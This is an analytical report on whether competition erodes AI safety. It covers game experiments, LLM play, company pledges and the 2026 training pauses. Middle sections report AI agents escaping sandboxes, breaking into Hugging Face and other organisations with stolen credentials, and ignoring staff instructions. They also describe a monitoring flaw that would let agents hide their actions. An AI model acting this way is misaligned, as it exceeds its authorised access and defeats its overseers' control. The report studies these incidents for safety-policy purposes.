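The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how the first participants behaved. People in this group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically clear after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence on whether people take more care when the danger is greater.

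### They did respond to their rivals

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. Patterns found this way are less reliable than successful predictions, because researchers who check many possible patterns will find some by chance.

The strongest pattern was that participants tended to do what their rival had just done. In one of the main regressions, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move is 0.832, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.3. A participant with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move (odds of 1 to 1) would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe move (odds of 2.3 to 1).

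A second analysis gives each pair of players its own baseline level of Unsafe play. In this analysis, the odds ratio for a participant who had just played Safe is only about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the larger figure may therefore come from differences between fast and slow pairs rather than from one player reacting to the other.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out participants' first-round choices. When the participant had just played Unsafe, the estimates show leaders slightly more likely to play it again. A simpler analysis that doesn't separate these situations finds no clear effect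 of position. The effect is also hard to isolate because a player can only get ahead by playing Unsafe more often than the rival, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to play Unsafe anyway.

The odds of choosing Unsafe later were about 1.3 times as high for participants who opened with it as for those who did not. When the analysis controls for the previous round's moves and the race position, the ratio falls to about 1.2 and is no longer clearly different from no effect.

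### Nobody raced alone

The researchers varied the maximum risk, but every participant had a rival, so the study can't show that competition itself causes unsafe choices. That would require a comparison group developing the same technology without a rival. Some of its members would probably choose Unsafe too, since it paid more in every round. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limit but still conclude that policy should concentrate on reducing competitive pressure rather than only on individual risk. They didn't test that advice, though their results are compatible with it.

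The setback also affects only the company that took the risk, while the rival keeps its earnings. The experiment therefore leaves out the hazard externality, the harm that one company's risk-taking can do to others. It can't show whether people would be more careful if their choices endangered others, or less careful if others bore most of the harm.

### Language models play more rigidly than people

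In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same two-player game against copies of themselves. They compared the models' first five rounds with those of 340 people from the original experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Main tendency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% | Mostly Safe at every risk level |
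| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% | Rival's last move is the best predictor |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% | Nearly always Unsafe at low risk, almost never at high risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% | No clear pattern |
| People | 56% | Very varied |
| Three Gemini Flash models (Google) | 73–83% | Mostly Unsafe, but less so as the risk rises |

A program that sorted the games by their sequence of moves found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, whereas every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano came very close to the human average, but about half its games fitted none of the patterns, so its average would have been a poor guide to whether it played like a person.

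The models also responded differently to risk than people did. As the maximum risk rose, Claude Opus 5 switched almost completely from Unsafe to Safe, which is roughly the best strategy for two identical players, based on the table of earnings. People changed their choices much less.

How a model played depended heavily on the personality assigned in its prompt, and this short instruction could matter more than the rules of the game. When Pham and colleagues changed the personality from the most cautious to the most risk-loving, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This doesn't show that models have stronger preferences than people, because the models were told to like risk, while people's own taste for risk was measured.

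The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, but only with the two OpenAI models:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% Unsafe | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% Unsafe | 87% | 84% |

Adding players didn't steadily increase or reduce Unsafe play. It also changed the payoffs and the prompt's length, and there was no matching set of two-player races. These figures therefore can't settle theorists' disagreement over whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

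In these larger races, GPT-5-nano without an assigned personality behaved somewhat like a competitor that fears falling behind, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time when last and 20% when leading. With a risk-loving personality, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal, too, occurs because Unsafe moves put a player in the lead. Position made little difference to how often GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe.

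It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension only on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff only 17%. The seven models in the comparison may be better at this, but nobody has checked. Five of the seven are small, cheap versions, although the paper's subtitle calls them "frontier" models.

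### Role play with companies and governments

Some older, qualitative evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually 8 to 12 people formed four teams, two playing the US and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, the teams divided their research effort and chose policies, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decided what happened. A team that reached the most advanced AI rolled dice to determine whether that AI was safe, and the odds depended partly on earlier safety work.

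The results are the recollections of three facilitators, who filled in record forms for only 17 of the games. They report frequencies in words:

| Event | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced when all research was public | Almost always |
| Governments raced through companies they supported | In most games |
| Governments raced each other directly | In a large minority |
| The side that was behind attacked the leader | In quite a few games |
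| Teams agreed to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly | In a few games |
| A party broke such an agreement | Usually |
| A team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns | Never |

Facilitators explicitly offered teams the option to delay in almost every game. Many of the players knew the dangers well, and in at least ten games most players worked in AI development or governance. Company teams often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it in their own research. Some groups paused development before reaching the most advanced AI, and those games often ended better.

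Cooperation usually followed a government's decision to nationalise a company or partner with it. The best outcomes also depended on players recognising the problem early, building trust over several turns and agreeing on ways to check compliance. Negotiations that started near the end of a game usually failed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to think that rival governments needed a guarantee that they would stay independent whoever won. Without one, the side that was behind could see the leader's success as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking.

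The game's designers built some of these results into the rules. They made companies advance faster than governments could respond unless the governments acted early. When teams signed a treaty, the facilitator secretly asked each one whether it would cheat, and made cheating harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. So the games can't confirm that verification works, but they show that players often chose to cheat when they had the chance.

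### What games can say about boards and governments

In the online experiment, one person had two minutes to make each decision, with a prize of £2 at stake. A company's board has weeks to decide, and it has lawyers, investors who may want more speed, employees who can resign, and a reputation to protect. These could make a company more careful or more reckless than a volunteer, so there is no simple way to predict companies' behavior from the 56%. The tendency to copy a rival is more likely to appear among companies too, since they watch each other closely, but its strength in the experiment is weak evidence of how strong it would be there.

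Role play includes more of the politics, but a team of two or three people represents an entire government. When players tried to nationalise an American company, for instance, the facilitator might simulate opposition in Congress with an extra roll of the dice. Most players came from Europe and North America, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found them less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The players portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, which is better evidence of what they expected than of what the Chinese government would do.

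The refusal to delay is also hard to interpret, because a simulated catastrophe kills no one and players near the end of a session may just want to see what happens. Real leaders would have more to lose both by going ahead and by letting a rival win.

Games are more useful for finding weaknesses in a plan than for estimating how often it would fail. In Intelligence Rising, companies signed agreements but secretly continued the banned research, and spies stole the work of careful teams just before the end. Anyone drafting an agreement between developers or states could ask experienced players to try to break it. A successful attempt would reveal a weakness even if real governments rarely behaved that way.

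## Has competition reduced safety work at the AI companies?

Models and games can suggest why a developer would cut its precautions, but only evidence from the companies can show that one did. Competition has weakened at least one important promise, since Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping a pledge in February 2026. There is less evidence that competition has reduced safety work itself, and the best-known complaint dates from a dispute at OpenAI in 2024. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training for safety reasons, although no agreement required them to.

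### Staff, money and computing power

The most direct evidence would be the share of each company's budget spent on safety, tracked over several years. Developers don't publish this data, so outsiders have to rely on promises, complaints and isolated figures.

The most specific complaint is still about OpenAI's broken promise to give a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team hadn't received the computing power because the company was concentrating on new products, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*. According to Income Magazine's *OpenAI creează o echipă de supraveghere, cu Sam Altman ca membru*, he also wrote that products had pushed safety into the background. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the company would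 keep to its 20% commitment, but he described it as a commitment to safety efforts, a much broader category than one team's research.

Leike was well placed to know what his team had asked for and what it got. His account doesn't show that competition was the cause, since a company without rivals might also prefer launching products to funding research. The work continued after the departures. Leike joined Anthropic's safety researchers, and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Other people may have left with similar complaints and kept quiet because OpenAI's employment contracts at the time indefinitely banned them from disparaging the company. Altman said OpenAI would remove the ban.

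In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the threat AI poses to humanity, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This resignation is weaker evidence of neglect than Leike's, because a warning about the technology is not an allegation that an employer cut a safety project.

The newer figures come mostly from companies describing what they have added. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the model activity it covers. That is a substantial increase, but it isn't 20% of all OpenAI's computing power and is unrelated to the earlier promise.

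Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from teams that train and run its models to work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others are following them, including senior technical leaders. Many of these people had been making models more capable, so the transfers take staff away from that work. But without knowing how many technical staff Anthropic has, outsiders can't say what share now works on safety.

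Some of the new effort also protects Anthropic's business. The company is building restricted computing clusters to prevent theft of its research secrets and its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works). Either could help a rival as well as a criminal. Competition may therefore increase spending on this kind of security while leaving less for safety research that brings no commercial benefit. A single total for "safety" would not show the difference.

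Anthropic also reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says AI tools are now uncovering flaws on this scale across the industry, so the number may partly reflect better ways of searching rather than past neglect.

### Time for testing before a release

Companies readily mention the releases they held back. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. In October 2026, he said the company had held back a much later model, Mythos, for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). But a company has little reason to announce that it tested a model for less time than its predecessor, so the known delays give too favourable a picture.

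Delays can also have several motives. Safety was probably one of them when OpenAI, in July 2025, postponed its first model in years that anyone would be able to download. Altman said the company needed more safety tests because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. Liberal.gr's *OpenAI* notes that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released a competing model the same day that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests, so OpenAI accepted a delay while a rival was moving ahead. But OpenAI had already postponed the model a month earlier, after what Altman called an unexpected and amazing result, and the head of the project said he wanted a model the company could be proud of in every respect.

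To tell whether competition is shortening tests, outsiders would need to know when each model finished training, which tests the company completed before release and which problems its testers had no time to pursue.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its central promise was "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise when it took effect on 24 February.

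The new version separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference matters most for the most powerful systems, where Anthropic thinks the danger could be greatest and its own commitment is weakest. For AI that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. For AI that could do the work of large teams of top researchers, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even attackers backed by leading states couldn't use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. At that level, Anthropic itself plans to attempt ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment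 and publish reports that outsiders have reviewed, but it doesn't guarantee that these steps would be enough.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so competition weakened the promise before the company had to choose between honoring it and keeping up with competitors.

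Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. When a single competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

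Neither commitment to delay covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. A developer is under the most pressure to cut its precautions in such a race, and a promise to pause would have had the most effect there.

Competition wasn't the only reason for the new wording. Anthropic said it couldn't yet specify which tests would show that a model had become dangerous, or which precautions would then be enough, and that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid. It had already loosened parts of the policy for reasons that had nothing to do with rivals:

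- In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter cycle made teams test often rather than thoroughly.
- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.
- In May 2025 it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that one of its security standards had to stop, because it thought they added little to the risk.

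These may be good technical reasons, but a company in a hurry could give the same ones, and the policy's history alone can't show which explanation is right.

### The argument over the change

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, defends the decision on the grounds that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, conclude in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

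The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that walking back a promise does harm even when the reasons are strong and the promise was never absolute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader of the essay on the forum LessWrong asked for evidence that Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance.

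If the pledge always had an escape clause, as the insider argues, the change was smaller than it seemed. But many people had then trusted the pledge more than its wording justified, and Anthropic benefited from that trust for over two years. Still, GovAI is right that a pledge that fails at the critical moment is more dangerous than no pledge if governments and rivals have been relying on it.

Anthropic also added some ways for outsiders to check on it. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, seeks outside reviews and promises not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. GovAI values the reports but notes that they still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

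By July the company had revised the policy four more times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the argument about collective action but redefines some of the danger thresholds. Under the February wording, a model would cross the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help a team with moderate resources and expert support. Under the July wording, it must be able to replace experts so scarce that there may be only hundreds in the world. But the weapon now only has to be capable of a catastrophe comparable to COVID-19, whereas before it had to be capable of a far worse one. It isn't clear whether these changes together make the threshold easier or harder to reach. Such changes can matter as much as a dropped pledge, because a company that makes a threshold harder to reach can postpone a safeguard without removing it.

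### How much depends on rivals?

Anthropic wasn't alone in making its safeguards conditional. Before this change, Miles Brundage had observed that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did. Version 3.0 goes beyond that exception.

Anthropic's old policy required care by default, though a careless rival might justify an exception. Under the new policy, Anthropic must delay to match its rivals in a close race only once it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. When nobody knows how careful rivals are, the default has shifted from caution to going ahead. Better evidence about rivals would therefore make Anthropic's commitments apply more often.

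In a September 2026 statement, OpenAI said it would respond appropriately, including by slowing or stopping, whenever going ahead posed "an unacceptable safety risk". In November, Amodei said Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that it could build AI safely. Neither promise includes an exception for competitors' behavior, but each company decides for itself when the condition applies, so an outsider would find it hard to show that either had broken its word.

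### Did haste weaken the precautions at OpenAI?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The break-in helps test whether haste weakens precautions, because OpenAI has described the protections it relied on beforehand and those it added afterwards.

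The model behind the attack was one of several that OpenAI had begun training in May and June for internal research. In many of the training environments, the company hadn't given agents internet access or a way to communicate with each other, yet a message board emerged. On 20 July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down a service it used for training, as described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

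OpenAI then isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network restrictions, reduced standing access privileges and removed potentially vulnerable shared services. Most of these are familiar methods that it could have applied more strictly before the attack. Help Net Security reports that meeting the higher standards caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research. OpenAI had avoided these by working to lower standards until then, whether or not anyone had deliberately chosen speed over safety.

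The company's monitoring also had gaps. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed it in a pilot project earlier in 2026. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

But OpenAI may simply have misjudged what its models would do. In July, OpenAI said that its earlier models stopped when they met a barrier, whereas a new internal model often kept looking for a way around it. During one test, staff told the new model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it published them on the public website GitHub because the benchmark's instructions called for that. Engineers used to models that gave up would have seen less need for strong barriers. The model that attacked Hugging Face also wasn't intended for release, so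 OpenAI had no launch date to meet when training it, though the company may still have wanted to stay ahead in research.

Other developers made similar mistakes. KTVU lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, disclosed between July and September. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, and Meta blamed a configuration error during a test by an outside firm. The companies might all be skimping on precautions under the same competitive pressure, or they might all have been slow to notice that models had changed. Haste would be a much stronger explanation if internal records showed that engineers had proposed better isolation and managers had refused it to save time.

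### The delays of 2026

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training. Including that pause, the two companies announced four significant delays by the end of November:

| Delay | Reason | Length | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned training run | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release |
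| OpenAI's September pause | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Training and use of its most capable models |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behavior | OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September | One model |
| Anthropic's autumn delay | A decision to require higher standards, without a specific incident | At least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of its next model |

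Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Pretraining is the earlier and most expensive stage, in which the model develops its basic abilities from a large dataset.

None of these delays stopped all work. During the summer pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI described the pause as a temporary slowing of "the pace of scaling". UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), citing the notes to Amodei's essay, reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will recover some but far from all of the lost time, and that it may extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January.

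OpenAI used the September pause to test its defences with teams of its own agents. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found ways to escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. The company fixed the flaws before resuming. It also says it has repaired every weakness that METR and Redwood found in its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified those repairs when they published their findings on 22 October. OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Keeping that restriction could reduce the danger for much longer than an 11-day pause.

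Anthropic's delay is the best evidence of voluntary restraint, because no incident at the company triggered it. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". In February, Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause, and its new safety framework didn't require the November delay.

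A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suspected that the pause might not be a real delay, because Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably expose such a public deception. The staff transfers also make a purely cosmetic delay less likely, and an independent evaluator could check whether the delay was real by comparing the original training schedule with the new one.

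### Did rivals gain?

OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Amodei also wrote of damaging delays, and called six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap were three months, six weeks would be half of it. But both companies have an interest in making their sacrifices look large, and their statements are the main evidence that anyone lost ground.

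Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had also continued to update its top models in the preceding months. The company's value fell from $2 trillion on 19 November, the day of its stock market debut, to about $1.3 trillion. AI shares were falling generally at the time, so the drop can't show what investors thought of the delay.

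A third LessWrong commenter estimated that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its safety problems in the autumn as Anthropic would lose by waiting. If so, neither company fell far behind the other, and the delays are weak evidence of what either would do if its closest rival were pulling ahead. OpenAI had also postponed its own stock market listing beyond 2026 while it worked on safety, which removed one deadline.

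These delays show that companies can hold back for a few weeks despite competition. They are much shorter than the delays in Gan's model of the race, where even an extra year for every developer left almost even odds of catastrophe. OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents, so they don't show that the company had taken enough care beforehand.

### Competition, doubt or a shortage of useful work?

A company may spend little on safety because it fears losing ground to its rivals, because its managers doubt the danger, or because its researchers have few projects worth funding.

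*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too simple to reveal much about deception or dangerous behavior. Amodei compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models offer plenty to study. Leike's complaint suggests that by 2024 at least one team already had more work than its computing power allowed. They could both be right, since one team can need more computing power even when the whole industry would gain little from a pause.

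The events of 2026 suggest that doubt about the risks also held back safety work. Competition from OpenAI's rivals didn't ease in July, yet the company greatly strengthened its precautions once it saw what its agents had done, so it had probably underestimated the danger. Amodei says the same incident helped convince him that the whole industry should slow down. But an incident can also make caution better for business, because another attack could drive away customers or prompt regulators to step in.

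Budget requests would help to separate these explanations. If safety teams regularly ask for staff or computing power and don't get them, a lack of useful projects isn't the problem. If their budgets go unspent, competition isn't the main problem. Managers' reasons for refusing requests also matter. Refusing because of a launch date suggests that competition is the cause, while refusing because they don't believe in the threat suggests that doubt is.

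The type of safety work that suffers can also help show whether the cause is competition or doubt about the danger. Competitive pressure would lead a company to cut the tests that delay a release but keep the security and reliability work that customers pay for. If the company doubted the danger, it would neglect research on catastrophic risks even when that research delayed nothing.

Researchers could also follow one company as its lead changes. If it shortened its tests whenever a rival caught up, while its own estimates of the danger stayed the same, competition would be the likely cause. If a common limit on speed gave every developer more time, a company that had limited its safety work because of the race would spend much of that time on safety, while one that doubted the danger would spend it on products. An embedded evaluator who could see budget requests, risk estimates and launch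 schedules could collect most of this evidence.

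## When is slowing down in a competitor's own interest?

A company might gain by slowing down if customers, courts and employees rewarded its caution, or if its rivals slowed down in return. Anthropic built its strategy around those rewards. Amodei writes that the company set out to show that it could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. He hoped the result would be a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety.

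### Can companies compete on safety?

In a race to the top, customers would pay more for reliable models, while developers of harmful ones would face lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Talented staff would prefer careful employers, and rivals would copy practices that worked.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, explains when companies have their own reasons to slow down for safety. Markets produce enough safety if companies and buyers both know how safe a product is, and buyers refuse to pay full price for a dangerous one. Liability law and regulation can make up for some of what buyers don't know. Askell and her coauthors thought all these incentives were weaker in AI than in other industries, because buyers can't judge a neural network's safety themselves, its developer may misjudge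 it too, and many of the people it could harm aren't buyers.

Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, a court could take everything it owned and recover only a tenth, so the law would give the company no more reason to prevent that disaster than a $1 trillion one. Insurers could charge careless developers more, but they would have to estimate the risk first, and Askell and colleagues note that the largest harms may be too big for any insurer to cover.

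Employees can press a company to be more cautious, but a cautious board can't always count on their support. More than a thousand employees at frontier companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Jan Leike moved to Anthropic after complaining that OpenAI neglected his team's work. Eadicicco and Goldman (2026), in *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*, recall that OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 because it feared he was moving too fast for safety. But employees threatened to leave in large numbers, perhaps out of loyalty or concern for their shares, and the board rehired him within days.

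A company soon loses any advantage with customers from a safeguard that rivals can easily copy, but a safeguard they can't easily copy leaves the rest of the industry as dangerous as before. Rivals can also follow a company that weakens its safeguards, as GovAI feared they would when Anthropic weakened its safety framework.

Sometimes a slower company does well even if nobody rewards it for being safer. Askell and colleagues point out that a later entrant can build on the leader's research and wait to see what customers want and regulators require. If that advantage is large in AI, companies have less reason to race than they think.

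### What buyers have paid for

Buyers pay for some kinds of protection. In the choice experiment in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), people were willing to pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training data. In the experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants paid for a label guaranteeing that their data wouldn't leak. In both cases people were protecting themselves, so neither result shows that anyone would pay more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon.

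Protecting customers' data can conflict with protecting everyone else from misuse. Starting with its Fable 5 model, Anthropic stored customers' prompts and the model's responses for 30 days, because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that banks and other regulated firms understood the reason but couldn't use the model. Letting Anthropic hold their data would have meant notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts.

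Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud storage and sends warnings to the customer's staff. This may turn out to be a better safeguard, since it also catches thieves using a customer's stolen credentials. But Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says eligible customers can go without data retention until the system is ready, so commercial pressure has suspended a safeguard for those customers for months.

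Large companies seem to choose models mainly for what they can do. TechRadar's *OpenAI models are the top favorites for enterprise users right now* describes a survey of technology chiefs by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that the intended use mattered most. It also found that 81% of the companies were using or testing at least three families of models, so they could easily leave a careless or strict supplier. An adviser quoted in TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback* says that decisions come down to cost, change management and risk to the buyer. Anthropic's India head goes further, claiming in Business Standard's *Responsibility, trust critical for AI systems* that "trust trumps everything else", but she has a commercial interest in that claim.

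The US government, a very large buyer, punished Anthropic for keeping ethical limits on its technology. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a $200 million contract that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It later asked Anthropic to remove the restrictions, and Anthropic refused. TechTarget reports that on 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. OpenAI said it had secured the same core limits, so this isn't clear evidence that a rival won business by having lower standards. But it does show that a developer can lose far more than one contract by refusing a customer.

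A refusal like Anthropic's can eventually benefit the company that makes it. Eadicicco and Goldman give the example of Apple, which refused to help investigators unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple took heavy criticism, but privacy later became part of its brand. However, Apple's refusal protected its own customers, whereas Anthropic's mostly protects other people.

A reputation for safety may also make a company less cautious. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively.

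### Why airlines are different

Airlines compete hard, yet flying is very safe. Passengers can't inspect aviation software any more than they can inspect an AI model, but they don't need to, because a crash is public within hours, everyone knows whose aircraft it was, and investigators can usually find the cause. Most of the victims are the airline's own customers, so carelessness hurts the airline's business.

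AI failures are harder to see than airline accidents. Anthropic discovered Claude's break-ins only when it reviewed its test runs. AI failures can also be harder to blame on anyone. Askell and colleagues mention the loss of trust in online information, a harm that many AI companies might contribute to without any of them being clearly liable. The airline industry has learned from many accidents, none of which threatened the whole world, but an AI developer may not get a second chance after a catastrophic loss of control.

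The break-in at Hugging Face is the closest AI has come to a plane crash. It was public, investigators traced it to OpenAI's agents, and the company made expensive changes afterwards. Amodei wants every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it, much as airlines learn from each other's accidents. But he notes that the economic damage was minimal, so the incident is weak evidence of how the market would respond to a disaster.

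Even airlines don't compete openly on safety. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, says airlines found that mentioning a fear people had about them did more harm than saying nothing. AI companies that advertise their caution may have the same problem. The race to the top should work best for frequent failures that customers notice, such as a coding assistant that deletes files, and worst for rare disasters that mostly harm people who aren't customers.

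### How much trust does restraint need?

Rewards for safety can help even if they don't fully offset what a competitor loses by being careful. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a competitor got 3 if both were careful, 2 if both raced, 4 if it raced alone and 0 if it was careful alone, so racing was the better choice however much it trusted the other.

Now suppose that customers and courts punish carelessness, so that racing alone is worth only 2.5 and racing together only 1. If a developer thinks its rival will take care with probability p, care is better if

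3p > 2.5p + 1(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 2/3.

If the careful developer also has enough loyal customers to earn 0.5 when its rival races, it needs to be only 50% confident that its rival will be careful too. These changes match three of the five factors that Askell and colleagues say encourage cooperation: a smaller gain from cheating, a worse result when everyone cheats, and a smaller loss for a developer that is careful alone. The other two are more trust and a larger gain when everyone is careful.

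Some company leaders say they are willing to slow down if their competitors do. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with an exchange from January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### A race against a rising safety threshold

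*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same two economists, examines when companies would slow down without such an agreement. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, less than 1. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits is possible only once the more capable firm exceeds the threshold.

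A firm's profit grows at rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at rate β for each unit of its rival's. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β a year. If both pace, moving along the threshold at speed g, their profits grow at only g(α − β) a year, but without danger. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to annual growth. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, both firms do better by pacing when the hazard is greater than this added growth.

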